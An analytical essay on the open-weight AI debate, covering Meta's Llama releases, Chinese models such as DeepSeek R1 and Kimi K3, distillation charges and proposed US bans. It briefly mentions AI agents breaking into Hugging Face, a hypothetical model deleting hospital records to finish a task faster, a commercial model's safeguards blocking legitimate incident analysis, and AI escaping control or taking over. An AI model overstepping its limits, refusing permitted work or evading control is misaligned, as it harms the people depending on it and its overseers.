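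*LLaMA*, Meta's technical paper, explains that the company trained fairly small models for much longer than usual. The Chinchilla paper had recommended about 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) for a model with ten billion parameters, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests at a tenth of the size, and it could run on a single graphics processor. Any laboratory with its own computers could apply this method immediately. Like OpenAI in 2019, Meta published methods that would help competitors while restricting access to the model file that would help spammers.

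The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

### A letter from two senators

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led a subcommittee on privacy and technology. They sent their objections to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in a US Senate letter (2023) on 6 June. They worried about "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment" and similar harms. They thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and asked what it had done to assess the risk beforehand.

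The senators' concern throughout was misuse. They did not complain that LLaMA would speed up AI, and they warned that concentrating expertise in a few companies "risks stifling innovation and market competition". They also accepted that researchers could do things with a downloaded model that they couldn't do with GPT-4.

The senators had evidence that LLaMA was more compliant than its competitors, but little evidence of harm. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. The actual uses they cited were people automating their Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down partly because it gave wrong answers. They acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT too, but argued that a company can update a hosted model when this happens.

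The note from the son is a test of the reply that the information is already public. Nobody needs secret information to write such a note, and criminals wrote them long before AI. A model adds cheap labour, because it can write ten thousand notes in good English, each for a different parent, and keep up the conversation with anyone who answers. To reassure the senators, Meta would have needed to show that fraudsters were not short of labour, or that banks and email filters would stop the extra attempts.

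### What the leak did for speed

Some of the best evidence about speed from that spring came from one of Meta's competitors. SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published in May, reproduces a memo by a Google researcher that an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad said they had confirmed that the memo was authentic, but that it was one employee's opinion rather than Google's and that they disagreed with it.

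The researcher described how volunteers had received LLaMA in early March as a raw model, not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Barely a month later they had added much of this training themselves, "with just days between major developments". With $100 and 13 billion parameters, they were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. The researcher concluded that giant models were slowing Google down, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

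The memo shows that publishing weights can greatly speed up some kinds of work. But the volunteers were mostly making small models cheaper to run and more like ChatGPT, which had been available for months. This spreads AI more widely without necessarily advancing the frontier. The memo does suggest one way the volunteers could have helped the leading companies. According to the memo, Meta was the clear winner, because so many people were improving its design for free and it could put their improvements into its own products.

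The memo is also evidence of race pressure, since at least one person at Google found the leak alarming. It doesn't show that Google moved faster or took less care as a result. The memo's forecast about customers turned out to be wrong, because three years later OpenAI and Anthropic owed their high valuations to customers paying for closed models.

### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta dropped the application process when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision that openness was "just not wise". Anyone could use Llama 2 for research or business, and Zuckerberg said a more open ecosystem would lead to more progress.

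The licence conditions show which risks Meta wanted to guard against. To limit misuse, Meta forbade a list of harmful uses. It also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, described as a way to freeze out competitors. And it forbade people to use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. The last two conditions protected Meta commercially against rivals that might catch up with its help, and Meta did not claim that they were for safety.

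### The protest in San Francisco

On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop publishing model weights. Their press release, which appeared in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), called the practice "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted companies to prove that an AI model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies and aircraft makers must. She objected to "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI".

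The examples in the press release concern misuse: phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and help with planning biological attacks. The protesters also pointed out that nobody needed to strip the safety training from Llama 2, because Meta had published a base version that had none. In one sentence they went beyond misuse, arguing that missing safeguards were more dangerous because developers were increasingly building language models into agents that act without a human in the loop. This is a different concern, since even a well-meaning person could lose control of such an agent.

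Nobody quoted in the press release complained that Meta was speeding up AI development. Elmore does campaign for a pause, but she made a different argument outside Meta's office.

### Meta's replies in 2023

Ten days before the protest, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he expected people to use AI "for good and bad ends", as they have used every technology, and mentioned phishing and misinformation as familiar examples of bad uses. He argued that if more people can test a model, they will find its weaknesses, which an open community can then repair.

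This only partly addresses misuse. Outside testers may well find that a model gives dangerous answers, and the developer can then fix the next version, but people who want those answers, such as fraudsters, will keep the old one. Open-source software has a milder form of this problem, since most people who run a web server want to install security patches.

LeCun told the senators that with an open model as the industry standard, AI would progress "faster, more reliably, and more securely". He treated speed as an obvious good, as Zuckerberg had in July, but his claim gave people who worry about acceleration a reason to worry more.

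He also addressed the fear that rivals would catch up, arguing that if American companies shared their current models, they could improve them faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. This is relevant because he accepted that a rival's progress matters. But he offered no evidence for the claim, and a rival can download published weights on the same day as everyone else. The argument works only if American developers learn much more from openness than foreign ones do, or if they always have something better that they haven't published.

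LeCun thought the idea of an AI taking over was mistaken. He told the senators that even the most powerful systems were far from human intelligence, since a child can quickly learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher and no household robot could. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him as calling the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous". The limits of current systems are a reason not to fear Llama 2, but a weaker reason for a permanent policy of openness, which LeCun did not propose. He said that not every model can or should be open, but he didn't tell the senators how to recognise one that should stay closed.

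In October he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "fear-mongering" and of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). All three do run companies that would gain from restrictions on free competitors, just as Meta gains from free models. But the accusation doesn't fit Elmore, who had no AI model to sell, and even if it were true, it wouldn't make Llama any safer.

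At the end of that month, LeCun and his colleague Joelle Pineau signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually had 1,821 signatures. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped copy GPT-2 in 2019, also signed. The signatories conceded that malicious people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety, and warned that the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

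Their statement mentions speed only as something desirable. The signatories hoped to accelerate people's understanding of AI's risks and to use openness in "a race to AI safety". Someone who fears the whole field is moving too fast could welcome both, but would still want to know whether openness speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rest of the field. The signatories admitted that they disagreed among themselves about how to release open models, so the statement was unlikely to settle that question.

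### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Meta's fullest defence was the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Zuckerberg published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He divided the harms of AI into intentional ones, in which someone uses a model to do damage, and unintentional ones, which ranged from bad health advice to an AI that copies itself or harms humanity in pursuit of a goal. He therefore distinguished misuse from an AI that escapes control, but he did not include faster progress as a harm of either kind.

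He made two main arguments about intentional harm. The first was that companies train models on information already on the internet, so people should ask whether a model helps a criminal more than a search engine would (the marginal-risk test). He conceded that individuals might one day use AI to work out entirely new harms from public information. His second argument was that, in that case, larger actors could check smaller ones. On Meta's social networks, for example, the company's more powerful AI systems already caught the weaker ones that spammers used.

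On unintentional harm, he argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. The table pairs these replies, and LeCun's claim about speed, with four different worries.

| Reply | Misuse by criminals | The whole field moves faster | A rival catches up | An AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is already public | Answers it for instructions, not for cheap labour | No answer | No answer | No answer |
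| Larger actors can check smaller ones | Answers it if defence is affordable | No answer | Only if the rival stays smaller | Only if the larger actors' AI obeys them |
| Many people can examine the model | Partly | No answer | No answer, since the rival can examine it too | Partly |
| Openness makes progress faster | No answer | Concedes the point | Only if the leader gains more | No answer |

The argument that the information is already public does not address the worry about a rival. Any laboratory can collect web pages, but Meta had used a great deal of computing power to turn them into a working model. A competitor who downloads that model saves the expense, even if the model contains no secrets.

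The argument about larger actors holds in some cases, such as when a bank has better software than a fraudster and can often stop him. But it assumes that the defender can see the attack coming and that defence is not much more expensive than attack. These assumptions are doubtful for an engineered disease, as in Bostrom's example of the cheap microorganism. Having more computers also doesn't help if nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, which was Alexander's objection to Altman's version of the argument in 2015.

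Zuckerberg treated China separately because it is not a small actor. He argued that closing models would not keep them from a state that is good at espionage, since a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly protected against theft. He said it would mostly deprive startups and universities. This argument directly addresses the worry about catch-up. It may overestimate how easy theft is, and stealing a model still takes more effort than downloading one, but anyone who wants to protect America's lead would have to consider it.

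He was also frank about Meta's interests. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and Apple's rules for phone apps had hurt it, so it wanted an open standard that no competitor controlled. He expected AI development to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. If he was right, releasing Llama neither hurt Meta much nor helped its rivals much. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that openness greatly speeds up progress, which other people at Meta continued to make. Hays (2024) reported from a conference that December that Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, thought AI would progress over the coming decades only "if we go the open route".

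### Was speed the real worry?

Meta's critics mostly talked about fraud, hacking and weapons, but a supporter of open models might suspect that some of them really wanted to slow AI down. The discussion under Elmore's (2023) call to protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, is a good place to check, because people who broadly shared her concerns were arguing there about what to tell the public.

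Some of them did think that talk of misuse concealed a different fear. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Elmore's statement that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and wanted the protesters to make clear that they opposed Meta's policy because of what later models might do. He accused Elmore of using one word in both a weak sense that is easy to defend and a strong sense that is alarming. Another commenter, called orthonormal, saw nothing to gain by "hiding under the banner" of moderate harms from present models when the real danger was to human existence.

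However, the fear they wanted to state openly was of an AI catastrophe, not faster progress. The two are related, since many people want AI to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. But a person can fear that publishing weights will let someone run a dangerous model without safeguards, even if it doesn't speed up AI development.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, planned to attend the protest although he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He worried that future models would help terrorists, and thought a single biological attack would probably cancel out all the good that Meta's openness had done. Someone called Prometheus did worry about speed, but thought Meta was the wrong target because three other companies were trying to build extremely powerful AI as fast as they could and Meta seemed to lag behind them.

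Tyler Johnston's reply to orthonormal came closest to showing a hidden wish for delay, though he posted it on a public forum under his own name. He compared frontier models to nuclear power plants and wanted companies to meet a long list of safety criteria before deploying them, partly for the direct effect and partly to gain time. To get such a law passed, he was willing to ally with people who cared about other harms, such as violations of intellectual property. He regarded this as building a coalition and denied that it was concealment. An opponent could fairly answer that a rule might be hard to satisfy if its supporters value delay for its own sake.

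In 2024 someone in the same circles asked online whether releasing weights brings artificial general intelligence closer. The person doubted it, because neither Meta nor xAI, which makes the Grok models, had revealed any interesting new method by publishing weights. Another participant agreed about Llama and Grok but worried about sufficiently advanced models. In this participant's view, deliberate misuse of those would matter more, and nobody could apply safeguards against an AI takeover consistently, because somebody would always run the model without them. The participant wanted companies that publish frontier weights to state in advance what would make them stop publishing.

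Others defended the worry about acceleration. They pointed out that volunteers had invented many techniques for controlling and adapting image generators once they had the weights of Stable Diffusion. Some expected the same with language models, and one explained that this would matter a great deal if AI is already close to general intelligence and lacks only the right software around it. In that case, letting thousands of people experiment with the software could bring it much closer. Participants who disagreed argued that open weights help safety research more than capabilities research, because safety researchers mostly want to examine a finished model, whereas capabilities researchers want to know how to train a better one.

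One participant wondered whether people who held the view about software might avoid saying so loudly, for fear of drawing attention to a shortcut. Nobody produced a document showing that this had happened. Most of the people who opposed open weights in these conversations named misuse, missing safeguards or future models, and treated acceleration as secondary or doubtful, though a few comments by people who chose to join a discussion can't show what a whole movement thinks.

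Another researcher's ranking from the same year shows how much people could disagree even about misuse risks alone. He thought people could easily worry too much about terrorists with bioweapons, and was more worried that a state such as North Korea might become able to kill billions of people. He doubted that open models would gain much power by spreading across the internet on their own, and was more concerned about AI systems inside influential institutions. He thought open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that people had time to prepare. If they caught up, he would require developers to give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights. Such a delay addresses misuse, although someone who wanted to slow down a rival would probably support it too.

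### The Chinese military chatbot

In November 2024 the confusion ran the other way, and people took a case of unwelcome use as proof that openness was helping a rival catch up. Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), published by Daily Maverick, that research institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with possible military applications. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute for international studies, identifies the underlying model as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

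An army that supports its operations with a downloaded model whose maker forbade such use is misusing the model, at least from the maker's point of view. But ChatBIT is poor evidence of catch-up. Its builders adapted a fairly small model almost a year after Meta published it. This saved them the cost of training one, but Chinese companies were also publishing open models by then, so the army might not have had to wait long for an alternative.

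Meta replied to both readings. It told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules, and that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. China's spending is a fair reply to the worry about China catching up, though Meta was an interested party and gave little detail. Meta's rules do not answer the worry about misuse, because they had not stopped the researchers and Meta could not take the weights back.

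William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he didn't see how America could keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese and American scientists work together too closely (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report reprinted by Profit). His argument is about knowledge passing between researchers and would be just as true if Meta had never published any weights, so it does not help anyone decide whether Meta should have published them.

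The same month, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use Llama for defence, which RSIS criticised. After that, Meta could no longer present its ban on military use as an objection to military AI in general, because the ban now depended on whose military it was. That distinction fits a worry about rivals catching up.

### A closed model and another open one

Meta became more secretive in 2025. In a July essay on what he called personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that such advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He did not say whether he had criminals, rivals or the AI itself in mind. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that Meta also made it harder that autumn for scientists at FAIR, its research division, to publish, by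 tightening internal reviews. It cites six people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Like OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4, the stricter reviews would hinder competitors more than fraudsters.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without releasing the weights. The news site Infobae described this as a turn to closed, proprietary AI after years of betting on openness with Llama, and mentioned that components of Llama had turned up in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order of events is consistent with Meta closing its model because a Chinese rival had profited from Llama, but also with Meta wanting to charge for a model it had spent a great deal on, or with Zuckerberg's concern about safety.

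Meta still supported open weights. In July it signed the companies' letter defending them, and a few days later Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that a ban would not work. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Publishing the weights of some models but not others is consistent with LeCun's 2023 Senate testimony that there is a role for both kinds of model. It is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. If a model is safer when everyone can examine it, then Meta had a safety reason to publish Muse Spark's weights too, and some other consideration must have outweighed it.

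## Chinese open weights: is the worry the openness or a rival's progress?

In the disputes over Llama, people feared what others would do with a model that an American company had given away. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, any help with catching up should go to its American competitors, because the Chinese developer already has the model and they can now download it for free. Someone who fears that China will overtake America therefore has good reason to worry about the progress the model reveals, but little reason to object to its publication. Yet American officials drew up plans in 2025 to keep Chinese open models out of American companies, and some of them revived the idea in July 2026 after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

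### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models on some tasks and had apparently cost much less to train. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The release also led people to ask whether America's limits on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, had failed.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls on chips now mattered more. He guessed that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold each year, so he thought a cheaper model was bound to appear, and the only novelty was that a Chinese company had produced it first. He argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions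 of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers might hide trade on that scale, but doubted that they could hide $100 billion of it.

Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, both it and America would have extremely powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, America and its allies would lead at least for a while, and might extend the lead by using AI to build better AI. He said the limits were meant to prevent Chinese military dominance while still letting China share AI's benefits for science and medicine. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but pointed out that they were beholden to an authoritarian government. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in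 the limits, though he insisted they were "not a way to duck the competition".

None of this depends on DeepSeek having published the weights. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had only offered hosted access. He called the availability of weights mostly "a red herring" in commercial competition. But he also said he didn't want China to get very powerful models, evidently meaning American ones, by theft or by release. Openness matters much more to catch-up when the leader publishes its weights than when the follower does.

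In the same interview, Amodei criticised DeepSeek's model for a separate reason. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, but thought they might be within a year or two.

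This is a concern about misuse, and the test rightly focuses on marginal risk by excluding what a search engine can find. The lack of refusals is a weaker complaint about an open-weight model than about a hosted one, since users could remove any refusals anyway. Amodei advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy if it copied Anthropic's safety methods. He did not offer chip controls as the answer to this concern.

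The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, also asked how someone who had warned about AI races could support a policy of beating China. Amodei's reply resembled Bostrom's argument about the value of a lead, applied to countries. If America were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be first. A country can keep a lead by going faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to hold China back because going faster uses up the time needed for safety. He conceded that the effort might be futile.

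His answer shows that the three forms of acceleration can conflict. If America builds faster to prevent catch-up, it makes the overall speed-up worse. Chip controls avoid this problem in principle, though they may make the Chinese government feel it has to hurry.

### From the announcement of Kimi K3 to its release

American officials had complaints about Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3. In June 2026 Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List the year before. Sellers need a licence to supply American goods and technology to foreign organisations on this list. The administration had delayed the listing for fear of worsening relations with Beijing. In April, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling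 of AI Models* (2026), the administration had accused China of stealing American laboratories' work by distillation. Quartz (2026) adds that the State Department told embassies that month to draw attention to such theft, and named Moonshot among the companies involved.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the date given in Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. American technology shares fell. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that support for a ban was growing inside the government. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

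- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- an official warning about Chinese AI laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models
- an order that companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four. Some of those colleagues had since left.

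On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. The companies' letter in defence of open weights followed on 24 July, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

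According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), a ban was meant both to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and to preserve America's lead. New evidence on the first reason arrived on 23 July. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This eases the worry about Kimi K3 and cyberattacks, at least for now, but not the worry about America's lead, because the model was close to the best American ones in general ability.

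The distillation charge is also about catch-up, and its importance is hard to judge. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that even Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was. But Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic and Moonshot are both interested parties, but both could be largely right, since Moonshot may have distilled earlier Claude models and still owe most of Kimi K3's ability to its own work.

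Even if the charge is true, it is a weak argument against open weights. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, pointed out that distillation as the government described it goes through accounts on an American company's hosted service, so it is a failure of that company's security. Moonshot could have done the same and kept its own model private. Kratsios similarly praised the small-scale distillation used in open development and condemned the covert, industrial kind. Within a week of the first report of a possible ban, the administration was publicly supporting open weights and directing its threats at copying.

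### Amodei's two worries and three measures

Amodei's 27 July post on Anthropic's website separates catch-up from misuse more explicitly than most statements in the dispute. He called catch-up his primary concern and misuse his secondary one. The primary concern is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than America and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of their own people. He wrote that it is "irrelevant" to this concern whether they publish the weights, and certainly whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service.

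His second worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones in these respects, wherever they came from, because developers lose control of the weights.

He supported three measures:

| Measure | How it addresses an authoritarian state's progress | How it addresses misuse and misalignment |
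|---|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling | Directly, since he thinks China can't build stronger models than America without them | Indirectly, by hindering the training of models beyond the reach of American law |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | Removes a way to build better models with few chips | Not his reason for it |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Not his reason for it | Directly, by finding dangerous abilities before release |

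He thought distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but could not make them equal or better. He also noted that many companies that distil American models publish their own weights, which may be why people confuse the two issues. In his view, what matters is that an authoritarian state is behind the copying.

Amodei then argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would help with neither worry. A ban wouldn't stop the Chinese government from building a model, or stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

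His argument works well for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover half of his second worry, because a model with an alignment problem can do damage even when an honest business uses it. Suppose an American hospital lets a Chinese model manage its computer network, and the model deletes records to finish a task faster. A ban would have prevented this. The example also supports testing, since an American model could do the same, but it shows that a ban would do more than "nothing" for his second concern.

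Open weights do have some bearing on the first concern, because they can help a rival progress. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. A company that is short of chips might then be able to keep more of them for research, though the effect is probably small compared with that of the chip supply itself.

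Testing may be the hardest of the three measures. Amodei recognised that it would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. Just Security proposed a less ambitious version, requiring models to pass tests before being sold in America. China already screens models before public release, though for political content. An American test could protect American customers from a flawed model, but attackers could still download a Chinese model that had failed it.

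Amodei also disagreed with what the companies' letter said about safety. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where even a successful defence takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions and mentioned recent research on training methods that might make open weights safer.

### The case against Anthropic

Many of Amodei's critics thought he was protecting his business. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had written before the post that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the laboratories, and Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. The Axios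 article *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign the companies' letter, while it was preparing to go public.

All three of Amodei's measures would probably help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects Anthropic's product, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one. He answers the last point by proposing to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls this the right structure but adds that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone. Just Security suggested that Anthropic wanted to use unproven allegations of distillation to remove its Chinese competitors from the American market. In his post, Amodei asks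 for unspecified "policy interventions" to deter distillation, which neither confirms nor rules out this motive.

Anthropic's commercial interest is obvious, but no document from inside the company shows that this interest determined its position. Amodei had also argued for chip controls 18 months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed, and in July he rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly.

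Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic sells models to the American government, including for defence, so its complaint must be that powerful AI is dangerous in "the wrong state's hands". The firm accepted that this might be correct as American policy, but said "it is not a safety argument".

Amodei had called his worries "national security concerns", so the objection doesn't show that he contradicted himself. It is more useful as a warning to readers who take the word "safety" to mean that his first worry is about accidents or criminals. His preference for one state also has limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. He told ChinaTalk that a lead would allow time for safety work, which is a safety argument. Its weakness is that it assumes American companies would spend the extra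 time on safety, while Anthropic's own reason for not pausing alone is that its American competitors wouldn't wait.

Some critics also found it hypocritical that Anthropic complained about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't address the worry about China, because distillation helps a Chinese company catch up just as much whether or not Anthropic behaved well.

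### A ban on American firms using Chinese weights

People gave at least five reasons for restricting Chinese models. The table shows what banning American firms from using these models would achieve for each reason.

| Worry | What the ban would change | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals | American firms would lose some tools for defending themselves | Criminals could still download the weights |
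| China catching up | Chinese developers would lose some customers and publicity | They would keep their models, methods and staff |
| Overall speed-up | Some firms would return to closed American models | Laboratories in both countries would carry on |
| Data security | Hidden flaws in Chinese models would stay out of American firms | Flaws in other models would remain |
| Injury to American sellers | They would lose a cheap competitor at home | They would still face it abroad |

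A ban might even increase the harm from misuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a commercial American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports that this took hours instead of the usual days and that no sensitive data left the company. An American open-weight model might also have worked, but a ban would leave companies under attack with fewer tools.

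The ban would do little to stop Chinese labs from catching up. Moonshot earns money from hosted access and subscriptions, so losing American customers would hurt it. But American firms would also lose a cheap model they could adapt, and it is unclear which country would suffer more.

Someone who wants AI as a whole to slow down has no clear reason to support the ban. If Ball is right that free models discourage investment in the frontier, banning them would speed up frontier development. If the signatories of the companies' letter are right that open models speed up innovation, a ban would mostly slow the spread of existing AI.

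Data security is a better reason for concern. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Scientific American that outsiders may not know what is in an open-weight model, or whether it will "phone home" with their data. The risk depends on how a firm uses the model. If it sends customer records to a Chinese company's website, that company receives them. If it runs the weights on offline computers, the records stay there, though the model could still have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure software in some situations. A ban would deal with both problems but would also forbid offline use, which is the safest kind. The 2025 proposal to make companies guarantee security and accept liability fits this worry better.

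In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, the software developer tombedor replied that publishing weights lets anyone look for hidden flaws. But those who look may not find them, because nobody can check a model with trillions of parameters by reading through it.

The ban best fits the worry about trade, since its main effect would be to protect American sellers. The complaint is that China is dumping, or selling abroad below cost to ruin a competitor's industry and then raising prices. Stout thought this claim deserved a hearing under trade law, where the accuser must prove underpricing and injury, but he also thought it was nearly self-defeating. A laboratory that gives its weights away can't easily raise the price later, because everyone still has the old copy. Tombedor added that free software from abroad doesn't destroy a supply chain as cheap solar panels can, and may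 help American firms that adapt it.

So a ban would do little for either purpose that Fortune reported, preventing a cyberattack or keeping America's lead, though it would suit the second slightly better. The officials who favoured it may simply have misjudged its effects, since none of the reports includes a document showing that they secretly wanted to protect American companies.

They would also have had trouble enforcing it. Stout explained that the Entity List, which Axios described as a way to cut off American access to Chinese models, restricts exports to a company and doesn't stop an American from downloading a public file. Stout added that emergency sanctions law exempts informational materials. Tombedor asked whether a model counts as Chinese once an American has retrained it. This is a practical question because roughly 70% of adapted models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese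 one, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

The administration didn't go through with the ban. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays the New York Times, reports that three senior officials had debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off after objections from Silicon Valley. In August the White House completed a framework for cooperating with companies before they release powerful models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models alone once they are public. Officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October none of the Chinese companies accused of distillation had been added to the Entity List.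 It instead describes bans on government purchases and new technical defences, such as a change by Anthropic that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract a model's reasoning.

### What Chinese officials and companies said

China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, rejected the distillation charge as baseless. Its spokesperson argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones to be the result of copying, and that some already led the world. The spokesperson also called the accusation a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none.

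This is a relevant answer to the charge of theft, but it is bad news for someone who shares Amodei's first worry. If Moonshot had copied Kimi K3, America could hope to slow the company down by stopping the copying, but China's progress is harder to stop if Moonshot built the model itself.

State media gave a similar reply. In the Global Times commentary *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, Su (2026) described distillation as an ordinary technique that anxious American politicians had relabelled as theft. Su presented open weights as part of a Chinese approach that puts more emphasis on spreading and using AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise attributed the American campaign against distillation to unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

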